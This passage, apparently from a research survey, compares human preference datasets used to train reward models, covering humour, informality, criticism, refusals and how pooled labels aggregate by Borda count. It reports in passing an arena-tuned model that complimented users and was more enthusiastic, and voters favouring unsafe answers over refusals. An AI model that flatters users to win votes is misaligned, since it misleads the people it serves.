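Movva and colleagues tested how well the features capture what raters care about, because comparing features between sources would not be very informative if they missed most of it. They used the features to predict the labels and compared the result with a reward model trained on the full text, measuring both by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

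| Dataset | AUC with features | AUC of reward model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

A few readable traits predict votes in the arena almost as well as a reward model does, but they miss most of what can be predicted in HH-RLHF. This may be partly because the method uses only the answers, and a reply that is fine after one question can be dangerous after another. Adding information about how the answers relate to the prompt raised a similar predictor's score on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, a larger gain than on most other datasets. The traits therefore give the least complete picture of the HH-RLHF contractors, one of the groups with opposite preferences on jokes.

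Another check used the explanations that some Community Alignment participants wrote for their choices, which the method doesn't use. Across 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The high random rate suggests that many features are broad enough to match almost anything. GPT-5 was also instructed to ignore direction, so an explanation praising an eco-friendly suggestion counted as matching the sustainability feature, even though participants mostly chose against such suggestions. The test is good evidence that the features correspond to things people notice, but it doesn't check whether the estimated preferences have the right sign.

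Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team also read 47 features that significantly predicted labels. They rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful for understanding the data. On HH-RLHF, using a different embedding model or random starting point produced similar features.

### Marking the same traits in every source

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so a Reddit feature and a PRISM feature are not the same measurement even if their descriptions are similar. To compare sources, Movva and colleagues wrote 12 traits general enough to occur in several datasets. GPT-5-mini then marked which answer, if either, showed more of each trait in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. The researchers ran the same regression as before, with length held constant, and left out a trait for any dataset where it appeared in fewer than 5% of pairs.

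| Trait | Helps an answer | Hurts an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of substantive advice | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Informal tone had a strong positive effect in the arena, but it was the most disliked of the traits tested in PRISM. Movva and colleagues found that preferences in Reddit and the arena tended to be opposite to those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Reddit and arena voters were unpaid, while the other three datasets used paid judges, but the five datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

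The researchers examined the datasets and then chose traits that looked interesting, so the number of reversals in the table doesn't indicate how often sources disagree in general. The traits also overlap. The description of informal tone given to GPT-5-mini included jokes, exclamations and emoji, so the results on jokes and on informality are partly the same finding.

### How large the differences are

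The features found separately in each dataset give a better idea of effect sizes, some of which are small. On Reddit, a joke or one-liner in place of detailed guidance raises the win rate by 3 points, so such a response wins about 51.5% of the time. This effect is probably not statistically significant, because 12 of the 25 Reddit features are significant and exactly 12 have effects of 6 points or more in either direction. A similar feature, for curt and dismissive quips with no practical advice, lowers the win rate by 3 points.

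Goyal and colleagues had found humour among the top comments of nearly every subreddit, but they didn't compare those comments with less successful ones. When the two are compared, humour has almost no advantage, at least on forums where people ask for help. Even equal success would be notable, because these jokes replace the advice that the person asked for. The contrast with HH-RLHF may come less from how much people like jokes than from voters accepting a joke as an answer when contractors don't.

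The evidence on informality is firmer. Reddit comments with slang or informal language gain 7 points, which corresponds to winning about 53.5% of the time. PRISM answers with a neutral, formal tone that avoids partisan language gain 9 points, which corresponds to about 54.5%. A small gap in reward-model scores is enough to reproduce such preferences, about 0.14 for the Reddit preference under the Bradley-Terry formula.

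Among PRISM's participants, answers that asserted a definite opinion lost 8 points, but answers that refused to express one on a controversial topic lost 14. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to engage with the subject in a balanced way and liked to see several viewpoints. The second conclusion is less certain, because the feature that most directly concerns presenting both sides' arguments had no effect.

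Criticism is the hardest reversal to interpret, because the word can cover different behaviour in different sources. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that leave out social and systemic critique gain 12 points, and direct practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique gain 36. The criticism these participants disliked was often unrequested comment on society. On Reddit, a critical reply is more likely to tell the poster that they are making a mistake. Movva and colleagues call the Reddit preference "anti-sycophantic", meaning opposed to flattery and easy agreement. The closest feature in Reddit's own list, cautionary and corrective advice, had no effect, so the Reddit side of the reversal depends on the comparison labelled by GPT-5-mini. Both groups might well agree about the same criticism if they saw it in the same conversation.

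The effect sizes are also not strictly comparable between sources, because the researchers selected pairs differently. For PRISM they compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. For Reddit they required the winner to have at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser. For the arena they excluded only ties. Leaving out close calls tends to make effects look larger, so a 9-point effect in PRISM might not be stronger than a 7-point effect in the arena, and the direction of an effect is more reliable than its exact size.

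### Refusals

The sources conflict most over refusals. In the arena, answers that refuse the user's request lose 31 points, the largest effect of any feature. A refusal would win about 34% of the time against an equally long answer that complies. Answers that use cautious framing, such as disclaimers or hypotheticals, lose 21 points.

In the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues found models correctly declining toxic requests while their rivals often produced unsafe text. Voters nearly always chose the unsafe answer, so irritation with models that refuse harmless requests could explain only part of the penalty for refusing. Arena answers that avoid sexual or intimate descriptions also lose 14 points. That figure didn't change when the researchers excluded every pair containing an explicit refusal, so voters were not just punishing refusals. However, a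 separate feature for producing erotic content instead of refusing had almost no effect, so the results depend heavily on the exact contrast that a feature tracks.

In HH-RLHF, answers lose 14 points for engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing, and gain 14 for giving no actionable harmful advice. Anthropic's instructions explain at least part of this. In some comparisons, workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the dataset records the other as preferred. The workers were therefore partly identifying harm for a client, whereas arena visitors were choosing what they wanted to read.

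In HH-RLHF, answers that express uncertainty or deflect the question lose 14 points, the same as answers that help with violence or crime. A reward model trained on these labels has to learn to favour refusals of dangerous requests and penalise uncertainty everywhere else.

### What raters agree on

Raters in all five datasets prefer direct answers that stick to the question, and this preference is often much larger than their opposing preferences on tone. In PRISM, an informative answer of several sentences gains 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. In Community Alignment, direct and practical suggestions gain 36 points, enough to win about 68% of the time. On Reddit, comments that answer the question with relevant information gain 8 points.

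Movva and colleagues report a second common preference, for structured formatting over paragraphs. The evidence is strong in two datasets. Headings, lists and bold text raise the win rate by 19 points in the arena, and writing prose instead of lists lowers it by 48 points in Community Alignment. The evidence from PRISM is less clear, because a single general response without lists or steps raises the win rate by 5 points there, but PRISM's 50-word limit left models little room for structure.

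The sources are nearly interchangeable for judging whether an answer is useful, but they differ on how a useful answer should sound and on whether the model should have answered at all.

### Rival methods

Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, also aims to discover preferences without specifying them in advance. It shows a language model individual pairs and asks for principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more creative answer". It then groups similar principles and tests which ones fit the labels.

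Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets, with the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF replacing PRISM. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were in one regression, 34 and 21 were significant. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broader principles and missed the arena's preferences for unsafe answers and Markdown formatting. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, and each method found features the other didn't.

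*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the group behind Inverse Constitutional AI, takes a different approach to comparing sources. It tests a fixed list of 40 traits, including politeness, humour, casual language and refusal, collected mainly from earlier research and online discussions. A fixed list can miss unexpected preferences, but it allows the same traits to be measured in every dataset. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marks which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, or that the trait doesn't apply.

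They summarise the result as

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs that differ in the trait. κ measures agreement between the trait and the raters' choices beyond chance, and equals 2p − 1, where p is how often the answer with more of the trait wins. It is on the same scale as a win-rate change, but the two differ because Findeis and colleagues don't hold length constant. The κ of a trait common in long answers therefore partly reflects their length.

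The strength score keeps rare traits from dominating the results. In the arena sample, the more offensive answer won 87% of the time, but only 70 of 10,000 pairs differed in offensiveness, so the strength score was close to zero.

### Where the methods agree

Findeis and colleagues studied three datasets: 10,000 arena conversations from the summer of 2024, about 8,000 from PRISM, and MultiPref, in which two experts and two non-experts judged each of 10,000 pairs. The table converts their κ values into win rates and shows in brackets the share of pairs whose responses differ in the trait.

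| The answer that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more polite | 50.5% (42%) | 63.0% (58%) | 70.5% (34%) |
| uses more casual language | 60.0% (12%) | 35.0% (17%) | 60.0% (7%) |
| uses more formal language | 53.0% (46%) | 64.5% (59%) | 61.5% (37%) |
| uses more humour | 69.0% (5%) | 42.0% (1%) | 73.0% (2%) |
| refuses to answer | 12.5% (7%) | 33.5% (16%) | 59.0% (5%) |

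The arena differs most clearly from the other two sources on politeness. PRISM participants and MultiPref annotators chose the politer answer well over half the time, while arena voters showed almost no preference either way.

The reversal on informality that Movva and colleagues found also appears with this method. The more casual answer usually wins in the arena and loses in PRISM. However, the arena's preference for casual answers looks weaker with this method. Only 12% of its pairs differ in casualness, and in the larger group that differ in formality, the more formal answer has a slight advantage. Length could explain part of the difference between the methods, because longer answers may often be more formal and only Movva and colleagues adjusted for length.

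On humour, the arena result supports Movva and colleagues and is considerably stronger than their Reddit result. PRISM's participants may dislike jokes, but its data can't settle the question. Its models rarely joked, so only about 1% of its pairs, or roughly 80, differ in humour, which is too few to distinguish 42% from an even split. The MultiPref annotators chose the funnier answer as often as arena voters did, which is evidence against the idea that anyone hired to judge answers will mark humour down.

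Both methods also show that arena voters dislike refusals and like structured formatting. Their results differ on follow-up questions in PRISM. Movva and colleagues found that asking one lowers the win rate by 5 points, but Findeis and colleagues found that answers ending with one won 58% of the time. The adjustment for length could again explain the difference, as could the slightly different definitions. Findeis and colleagues did not analyse labels from Reddit, HH-RLHF or Community Alignment, so their results cannot confirm the reversal on criticism or the contractors' dislike of jokes.

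### How far to trust the automatic judges

Both comparisons between sources rely on a language model to decide which answer is more polite, critical or informal. Findeis and colleagues checked this more closely than most, by having two of them mark ten traits in 101 arena pairs without seeing the model's decisions. When both thought politeness applied, they always agreed on which answer was more polite. But their agreement on whether it applied at all was barely better than chance.

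They also tried a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on a set of answers from different AI models. The two judges usually agreed on the direction of a difference, but some of their largest disagreements were about politeness and casualness. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as considerably more polite than GPT-4o's, with a strength of 0.47, while Claude Haiku rated them as less polite, at −0.22. On casual language, the judges gave GPT-5.1 Chat strengths of 0.03 and 0.63.

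These disagreements concern the traits that matter most for comparing sources. They don't necessarily undermine the comparisons, because a single judge labelled every dataset, so any unusual but consistent idea of politeness would apply to all of them. Arena voters' indifference would then still be a real difference from PRISM, but perhaps about something other than what most people call politeness. Using the same judge everywhere would not help if it labelled a trait differently in a debate about abortion than in a request for a poem, which could also happen. It is reassuring that the two studies agree on informality, since they used judges from different companies.

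### From a slight preference to a personality

Findeis and colleagues also examined the special version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the arena in April 2025. They gave the public version the same prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the answers. The arena version was more verbose (strength 0.97), more enthusiastic (0.95), more likely to compliment the user's question (0.92), friendlier (0.92) and more casual (0.83). A strength close to 1 means the difference appeared in nearly every pair.

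Arena voters' preferences for these traits had been much weaker in the summer of 2024. The more enthusiastic answer won 58.5% of the time, the one that complimented the user more won 56.5%, and the friendlier one won 53%. Meta may have exaggerated these traits much more than a typical vote would justify, or voters' tastes may have changed since.

In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs of answers. Non-experts favoured longer answers more strongly than experts did, with strengths of 0.37 in both non-expert samples and 0.30 and 0.32 in the expert samples. GPT-4 Turbo's strength was 0.38. Even on the traits where these judges differed most, they preferred the same direction. Expertise weakened some preferences, but it produced no gap as large as the one between the arena and PRISM on casual language.

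## 2025 to 2026: testing whether the raters cause the difference

The forum voters and contractors judged different answers to different questions, under different instructions, so the reversals may not come from differences in taste, such as forum voters liking jokes and contractors disliking them. The cause determines the remedy. A developer can rewrite guidelines that discourage jokes, or collect lighter prompts, but recruiting different people would help only if the raters themselves are the reason.

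### How identical raters could produce a reversal

Suppose all raters have the same taste, and a joke beats a plain answer 60% of the time when the question is light-hearted and 30% when it is serious. On a forum where 80% of the questions are light-hearted, jokes win 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54% of comparisons, a win-rate change of +8 points. In a contractor project where only 20% are light-hearted, they win 36%, a change of −28 points. The sign of the change reverses even though forum voters and contractors would make the same choices on the same questions. Neither holding length constant nor collecting more labels would remove this difference.

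Movva and colleagues describe how a dataset is made with a three-step formula. Raters are responsible only for the last step, labeling the answers to a given prompt. Each source's results average these labels over its own prompts and answers, which differ from those of other sources in several ways.

| Source | Who wrote the answers | Whose question it was | Instructions to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
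| Reddit | Forum members | Someone else's | None |
| Chatbot Arena | Two of many models | The voter's own | None |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's models | The worker's own | Choose the more helpful reply, or the more harmful one |
| PRISM | Up to four of 21 models | The participant's own | No guidelines on quality |
| Community Alignment | One model asked for diverse values | The participant's own, or a ready-made one | Follow your own opinion |

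Who wrote the answers could matter a great deal for jokes. People wrote the Reddit jokes, and moderators had already removed some of the bad ones. Anthropic's early models wrote the jokes in HH-RLHF, so a contractor who rejected one may simply have found it unfunny. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same request, but the answers they saw varied in such different ways that the two groups had little chance to express the same preferences.

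Reddit voters are also onlookers, so a flippant reply to a stranger's question about a failed loaf does them no harm, while contractors judge replies to messages they wrote themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because arena visitors write their own prompts and still reward jokes. But onlookers seem to judge differently in some respects. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, studied outsiders who rated logged conversations between users and recommendation chatbots. The outsiders' scores for many separate qualities mostly reflected one overall impression.

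The voting page can affect the result too. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) uses jokes from two websites for oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which people compete to give the funniest reply to a prompt. One site, Bokete, shows voters the current count for each reply, which can draw more votes to replies that are already popular. The other, Oogiri-Chaya, is designed to prevent this. The two communities could therefore pick different winners for reasons unrelated to their sense of humour.

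Contractors' labels may not reflect their own tastes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the term "extension" for projects in which annotators apply the designers' judgement on a larger scale. Its main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". In such a project, a contractor who enjoys jokes but knows that the client doesn't would be right to reject them. The reversal would still reflect a norm of the source, since instructions are one way norms enter the feedback, but it wouldn't show what contractors like.

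### The sustainability example

The prompts and answers in a dataset can make raters appear to hold an opinion they may not hold. Raters in Community Alignment appeared to dislike sustainability, which Movva and colleagues attributed to the topic being irrelevant to the prompts. In one of their published examples, someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer put sustainability "at the forefront of fashion choices" and recommended renting or thrift shopping. In another, a beginner wanted help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of being online. Most people would probably reject these answers whatever they thought about the climate.

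The strength of the dislike also differed significantly with participants' politics and country, which suggests that raters' opinions had some effect beyond the mismatch between questions and answers. The published test does not give the size or direction of those differences. Separating the effect of opinion from that of irrelevance would require prompts for which sustainability is relevant, such as a question about insulating a house.

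### Two groups judging the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) removed the differences in prompts and answers by using datasets in which two groups had judged the same pairs. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, leaving no clear expert verdict on them, so the main analysis includes only the 2,885 pairs on which the two members of each group agreed with each other.

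The second dataset came from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots. Both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had voted on pairs of responses, and Jha again kept only the pairs on which each group was unanimous.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Experts and crowdworkers | Authors and recruited experts |
| Pairs | 2,885 | 246 |
| Different verdict, counting ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
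| Opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Restricting the comparison to unanimous pairs affects the result. When Jha included every MultiPref pair and used a rule to settle split verdicts, the share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule.

Experts and crowdworkers can disagree on individual comparisons and still rank models the same way, because their disagreements partly cancel. For example, experts might prefer the first of two models in 60 of 100 comparisons. If crowdworkers reverse five of those 60 verdicts and four of the other 40, nine labels change but the first model still leads with 59 wins.

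The cancellation is less reliable when many models are close together. Jha estimated that switching groups changes the gap between two models' win rates by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Ten evenly spaced models covering the same range as the six in MultiPref would be 2.2 points apart, so each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping places. There are nine such pairs, and the chance of at least one swap is

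1 − (1 − 0.199)⁹ ≈ 0.86

The chance is 0.28 for six evenly spaced models and almost 1 for twenty. The estimate assumes that the changes are independent, and Jha had only six models to check it against. But the small number of models is clearly a large part of why the ranking didn't change.

Jha warns that reward models are exposed at any size because they train on individual labels. This is partly right, but reversals scattered at random act as noise, which a large dataset averages out. A reward model would learn different norms only if the reversals followed a trait of the answers, for instance if crowdworkers kept choosing the funnier answer where experts chose the plainer one. Jha did not sort the reversals by trait.

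### How many reversals would happen anyway

People are inconsistent, so even two groups with identical tastes would sometimes prefer different answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before only 68.0% of the time.

That figure gives a rough idea of what inconsistency could do to MultiPref. Assume that every rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability p. Two choices then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. If two groups have two such raters each, and both groups are unanimous, the chance that they name opposite winners is

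2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)² ≈ 0.11

So two groups with no difference in taste could produce opposite winners on about 11% of unanimous pairs, slightly more than the 9.2% that Jha found. The calculation leaves out ties, treats all pairs as equally difficult and uses a consistency figure from a small study of other answers, but it shows that 9.2% is not in itself evidence of two cultures. With four experts per pair, Jha could have measured how often two experts chose the opposite winner from the other two and used that rate as a baseline.

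Some of the difference between the MultiPref groups is probably real. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Findeis and colleagues had also found that MultiPref's non-experts favour long answers somewhat more than its experts do.

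Even a clear difference here would reflect expertise, since both groups were doing the same kind of paid task. Few other public datasets allow such a test. Jha could not use PRISM, because only one participant judged each conversation, or HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, because it contains combined scores without recording who gave them.

### Disagreement inside one source

Community Alignment has enough ratings per person to show how much people differ within a single source. Movva and colleagues allowed each annotator to have their own preference about a trait:

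P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + βₐ × feature value + γ × difference in word count)

Here βₐ is the slope for annotator a. The slopes follow a bell curve with mean β, the average preference, and standard deviation τ, which measures how much annotators differ. The table's last column gives the share of annotators who lean the opposite way from the average. The first figure is the researchers' own estimate, and the others are calculated from β and τ.

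| Trait of the answer | Average slope (β) | Spread (τ) | Lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts in plain prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |

Annotators disagree far more about whether an answer should use prose or lists than about any other trait. For the traits that divide them least, such as whether an answer discusses food, τ is 0.07 or 0.08. These differences are unlikely to be noise. When the researchers randomly split the annotators into two halves, the order of the traits by spread was similar in both, with a correlation of 0.77.

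Converting the slopes to win-rate changes makes them easier to compare with other results. For the traits in the table, a slope of 0.1 is a change of roughly 9 to 14 points, so a spread of 0.22 means that annotators typically differ from the average by 20 to 30 points. On informality, the gap between Reddit and PRISM is about 16 points (slang gains 7 on Reddit, and a neutral, formal tone gains 9 in PRISM). The traits are different, but the rough comparison suggests that on the more divisive traits, people within one source can differ from one another at least as much as two sources do.

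Some of this variation follows demographic lines, as with age in HUMAINE. Preferences about prose and lists differed by age, education and gender. Political leaning most clearly affected whether people preferred cultural or spiritual reflections to practical details, and country affected the appeal of cautious choices that respect authority. These results come from significance tests, which can detect very small differences in a dataset this large. The data cover only English conversations, so the results may not describe what people in France or Brazil prefer in their own languages.

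The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is better suited to comparing countries, because everyone chose among the same professionally translated answers. Choices varied widely within every country, so nationality would be a poor guide to what an individual wants. The survey can't compare kinds of feedback source, because the same polling company recruited everyone.

### Different people or different behaviour

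When individuals vary this much, a source can acquire a distinctive taste through who joins it. A website that happened to attract the 18% of annotators who prefer prose would reverse the strongest preference in Community Alignment, even if nobody adapted to a norm. Park and colleagues' finding that the same people write differently in different subreddits suggests another explanation, that people adapt to each community's norms. Both would count as raters causing the difference, but a developer who recruited forum members as contractors would keep their tastes if they had them before joining, and might lose them if they had adapted to the forum.

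Chance can have the same effect when a group is small. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. If contractors differ about jokes as much as Community Alignment's annotators differ about sustainability, the average slope of 20 randomly chosen people would vary by about 0.05 (0.22/√20), or roughly 4 to 7 points of win rate. Some of what looks like contractor culture could therefore be the taste of a few prolific workers.

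Ratings of humour may be especially sensitive to who the raters are. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) compares how well a group's average opinion predicts its members' opinions of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. The average was least useful for jokes, with a predictive power of 0.34 among 11,067 people who had rated the same 150 jokes.

### Jokes and three audiences

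The closest thing to a test of humour across sources is a competition entry, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026). To choose the funniest of many machine-written jokes, Tikhonov and Ivanov had to predict what an audience would like. They used votes from Reddit, judgements by paid raters recruited through Scale AI, and 2,543 comparisons from Humor Arena, a small website where visitors choose between one-liners by different models.

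A language model compared the jokes in each pair on 17 aspects, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour. The researchers then trained a simple predictor for each audience and tested it on the other two audiences. The table shows how often each predictor picked the joke the audience preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
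|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

No predictor trained on one audience scored below 50% on another, as it would have if their tastes were opposite. The predictor trained on paid raters predicted Reddit votes better than it predicted the raters' own choices, so the two audiences seem to share some idea of a good joke. Tikhonov and Ivanov found that a clear punchline and a subverted expectation mattered in all three datasets.

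The predictor trained on Reddit was barely better than guessing elsewhere. This could be because Reddit has its own sense of humour, or because each audience judged different jokes. Reddit's jokes came from its members, while Humor Arena's came from models. A predictor that relies on a kind of joke models rarely write will fail on Humor Arena, even if visitors there would have loved such jokes. The much larger joke collection compiled by Spangher and colleagues has the same limitation.

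The task also differed from the one in the original reversal, because these audiences chose between two jokes, while the HH-RLHF contractors turned down jokes that took the place of advice. Someone can share a Reddit voter's sense of humour and still not want jokes from an assistant.

### Recruited annotators and real votes

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) may look like a direct comparison of forum voters with recruited raters. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Quora and Zhihu, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. Answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and expressive, and slightly less explicit in their reasoning.

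The researchers also asked 100 university students which answer they would rather like or endorse in each of 400 pairs. When a model had written the AI answer directly, with no real answer as an example, most students preferred it to the real one in 60.4% of pairs. Most thought the AI answer looked more human in only 6.7% of those pairs. The AI answers contained more explicit reasoning, but this does not establish that the students valued reasoning while voters valued flair.

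The study can't support that conclusion, because the students always chose between an AI answer and a real one, while the websites' users never voted on the AI answers. The students may have preferred the AI answers for being more complete or polished, and the websites' users might have done the same.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark could already support a better test. It includes 900 questions with one real answer at each of the four levels, which gives six pairs per question and 5,400 in total. Students could judge these pairs without seeing the votes, and the researchers could check how often the students picked the more popular answer. Disagreement would still have several possible causes, since votes also depend on timing, the author's reputation and where the site displays an answer.

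### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked forum voters, arena visitors, contractors and recruited participants to judge the same pairs of answers. To run such an experiment, researchers would take questions from all four sources and write two answers of equal length to each. In some pairs, only one answer would contain a joke, and in others, one answer would criticise the user's plan while the other encouraged it. Within each group, the researchers would randomly assign some raters to choose whichever answer they liked and others to follow a company's guidelines for a polite assistant.

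If the questions cause the reversal, all four groups should accept jokes in reply to forum questions and reject them in reply to contractors' questions. If the instructions cause it, the groups should make similar choices whenever they have the same instructions. Any gap that remained when the groups had the same questions and instructions would have to come from the raters themselves, including any habits they bring from their platforms.

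Researchers have already varied instructions in a similar way for a simpler task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes separate experiments on training the raters and on rewording the question. The participants gave preferences about a simulated delivery task, so the results may not carry over to judgements of tone.

The experiment would not have to be very large to test informality. Slang wins about 53.5% of the time on Reddit, and the PRISM result for formal language suggests a rate of about 45.5% in PRISM. Detecting a gap of that size would take roughly 600 independent choices per group, and more in practice because choices by the same person or about the same pair are not independent. Reddit's slight preference for jokes would be much harder to confirm, since distinguishing a 51.5% win rate from an even split would take almost 9,000 choices.

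A harder problem is that recruiting forum members into a paid study removes the audience and the visible earlier votes that may sustain the forum's norm. If the members made the same choices as contractors in the study, it would be unclear whether their votes on the forum had ever reflected a different taste. Researchers could address this by randomly assigning each person in a single group to judge the pairs on either a plain survey page or a working copy of a forum, with visible scores and replies.

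## What a reward model learns when sources are mixed

Developers can combine feedback sources without knowing why the sources disagree. The simplest way is pooling, which means training one reward model on all the labels as if they came from one source. When two sources favour opposite behaviour, pooling can hide both preferences. For example, informality slightly helps an answer on Reddit and slightly hurts one in PRISM, so a reward model trained on an equal mix would learn to give informality almost no weight.

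With three or more kinds of answer, the outcome is harder to guess.

### Averaging by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context affects the labels, ordinary training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating the other answers.

The result follows from how training fits the scores. A reward model has only one number per answer, so it usually can't reproduce every win rate, but it can match each answer's average. The training penalty is lowest when, for every answer a,

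average over b of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The right-hand side is the Borda score, and an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher r. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this link to the mathematician Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that a single set of underlying scores generates all the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the ranking still follows Borda count when the choices come from people or sources with different preferences.

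Suppose a question has three possible answers: a joke, a plain answer and a formal one. From best to worst, forum voters rank them joke, plain, formal, while contractors rank them plain, formal, joke. Raters always follow their group's ranking and compare all pairs equally often, and the forum supplies a share w of the labels.

The joke beats either rival only when a forum voter judges, so its Borda score is w. The plain answer always beats the formal one and beats the joke when a contractor judges, so its win rates of 1 and 1 − w average to 1 − w/2. The formal answer never beats the plain one and beats the joke only when a contractor judges, so it scores (1 − w)/2.

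| Forum's share of labels | Joke | Plain | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The joke wins only when w is greater than 1 − w/2, which means the forum must supply more than two thirds of the labels. Dataset size can easily determine whether it does. The Stanford dataset of Reddit votes has about 385,000 pairs, and the version of HH-RLHF in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) has 158,530. Pooling everything would give the forum 71% of the labels, so the joke would win if the raters behaved like those in the example. If a developer used only 300,000 Reddit pairs to save computing time, the forum's share would fall to 65% and the plain answer would win, even though nobody had made a decision about jokes.

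Developers can tune the mix without deliberately deciding how much each kind of data should count. For one of its baselines, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) tried adding honesty and harmlessness data at a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the amount of helpfulness data, and reported results for the ratio with the best average test score, usually a tenth. When the ratio is chosen this way, the choice of tests determines how much harmlessness counts.

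The result also depends on which answers are compared. Nobody in the example ranks the formal answer first, but including it affects which answer wins. If raters compared only the joke and the plain answer, the joke would need just over half the labels to win. Adding the formal answer helps the plain one, because both groups prefer plain to formal. At a forum share of 60%, a majority prefers the joke to each of the other answers, yet the joke comes second overall. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failing of Borda count.

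Borda count can also reward insincere voting. With the same 60% share, forum voters could make the joke win by pretending to prefer the formal answer to the plain one, which would cut the plain answer's score from 0.70 to 0.40. Reddit voters probably don't think about reward models when they vote, but a group that knew its votes would train one could try this.

The theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. In real training data they don't, so an answer's score also depends on which other answers it was compared with. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless answers and changes as developers collect more data. The two-thirds threshold is specific to this example and isn't a rule for mixing real datasets.

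### Average benefit

Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose forum voters get a benefit of 10 from the joke, 1 from the plain answer and 0 from the formal one, while contractors get 0, 1 and 0.5. In an equal mix, the average benefit is 5 for the joke, 1 for the plain answer and 0.25 for the formal one, yet the joke loses to the plain answer on Borda count, 0.50 to 0.75. The joke has the highest average benefit whenever the forum supplies more than 10% of the labels, but it wins on Borda count only when the forum supplies more than two thirds.

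More labels wouldn't help. If forum voters got a benefit of only 1.1 from the joke, they would still rank the answers the same way, so the labels would be identical, but the plain answer would have the highest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons alone.

Ratings contain some of the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people could report the benefit of each answer as a number, ordinary regression on those numbers would recover the average benefit. PRISM's scores from 1 to 100 are closer to such numbers than forum votes are, although one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

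Average benefit isn't always a better goal. In the Pell Grant example, it would protect the low-income students who badly need the information, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

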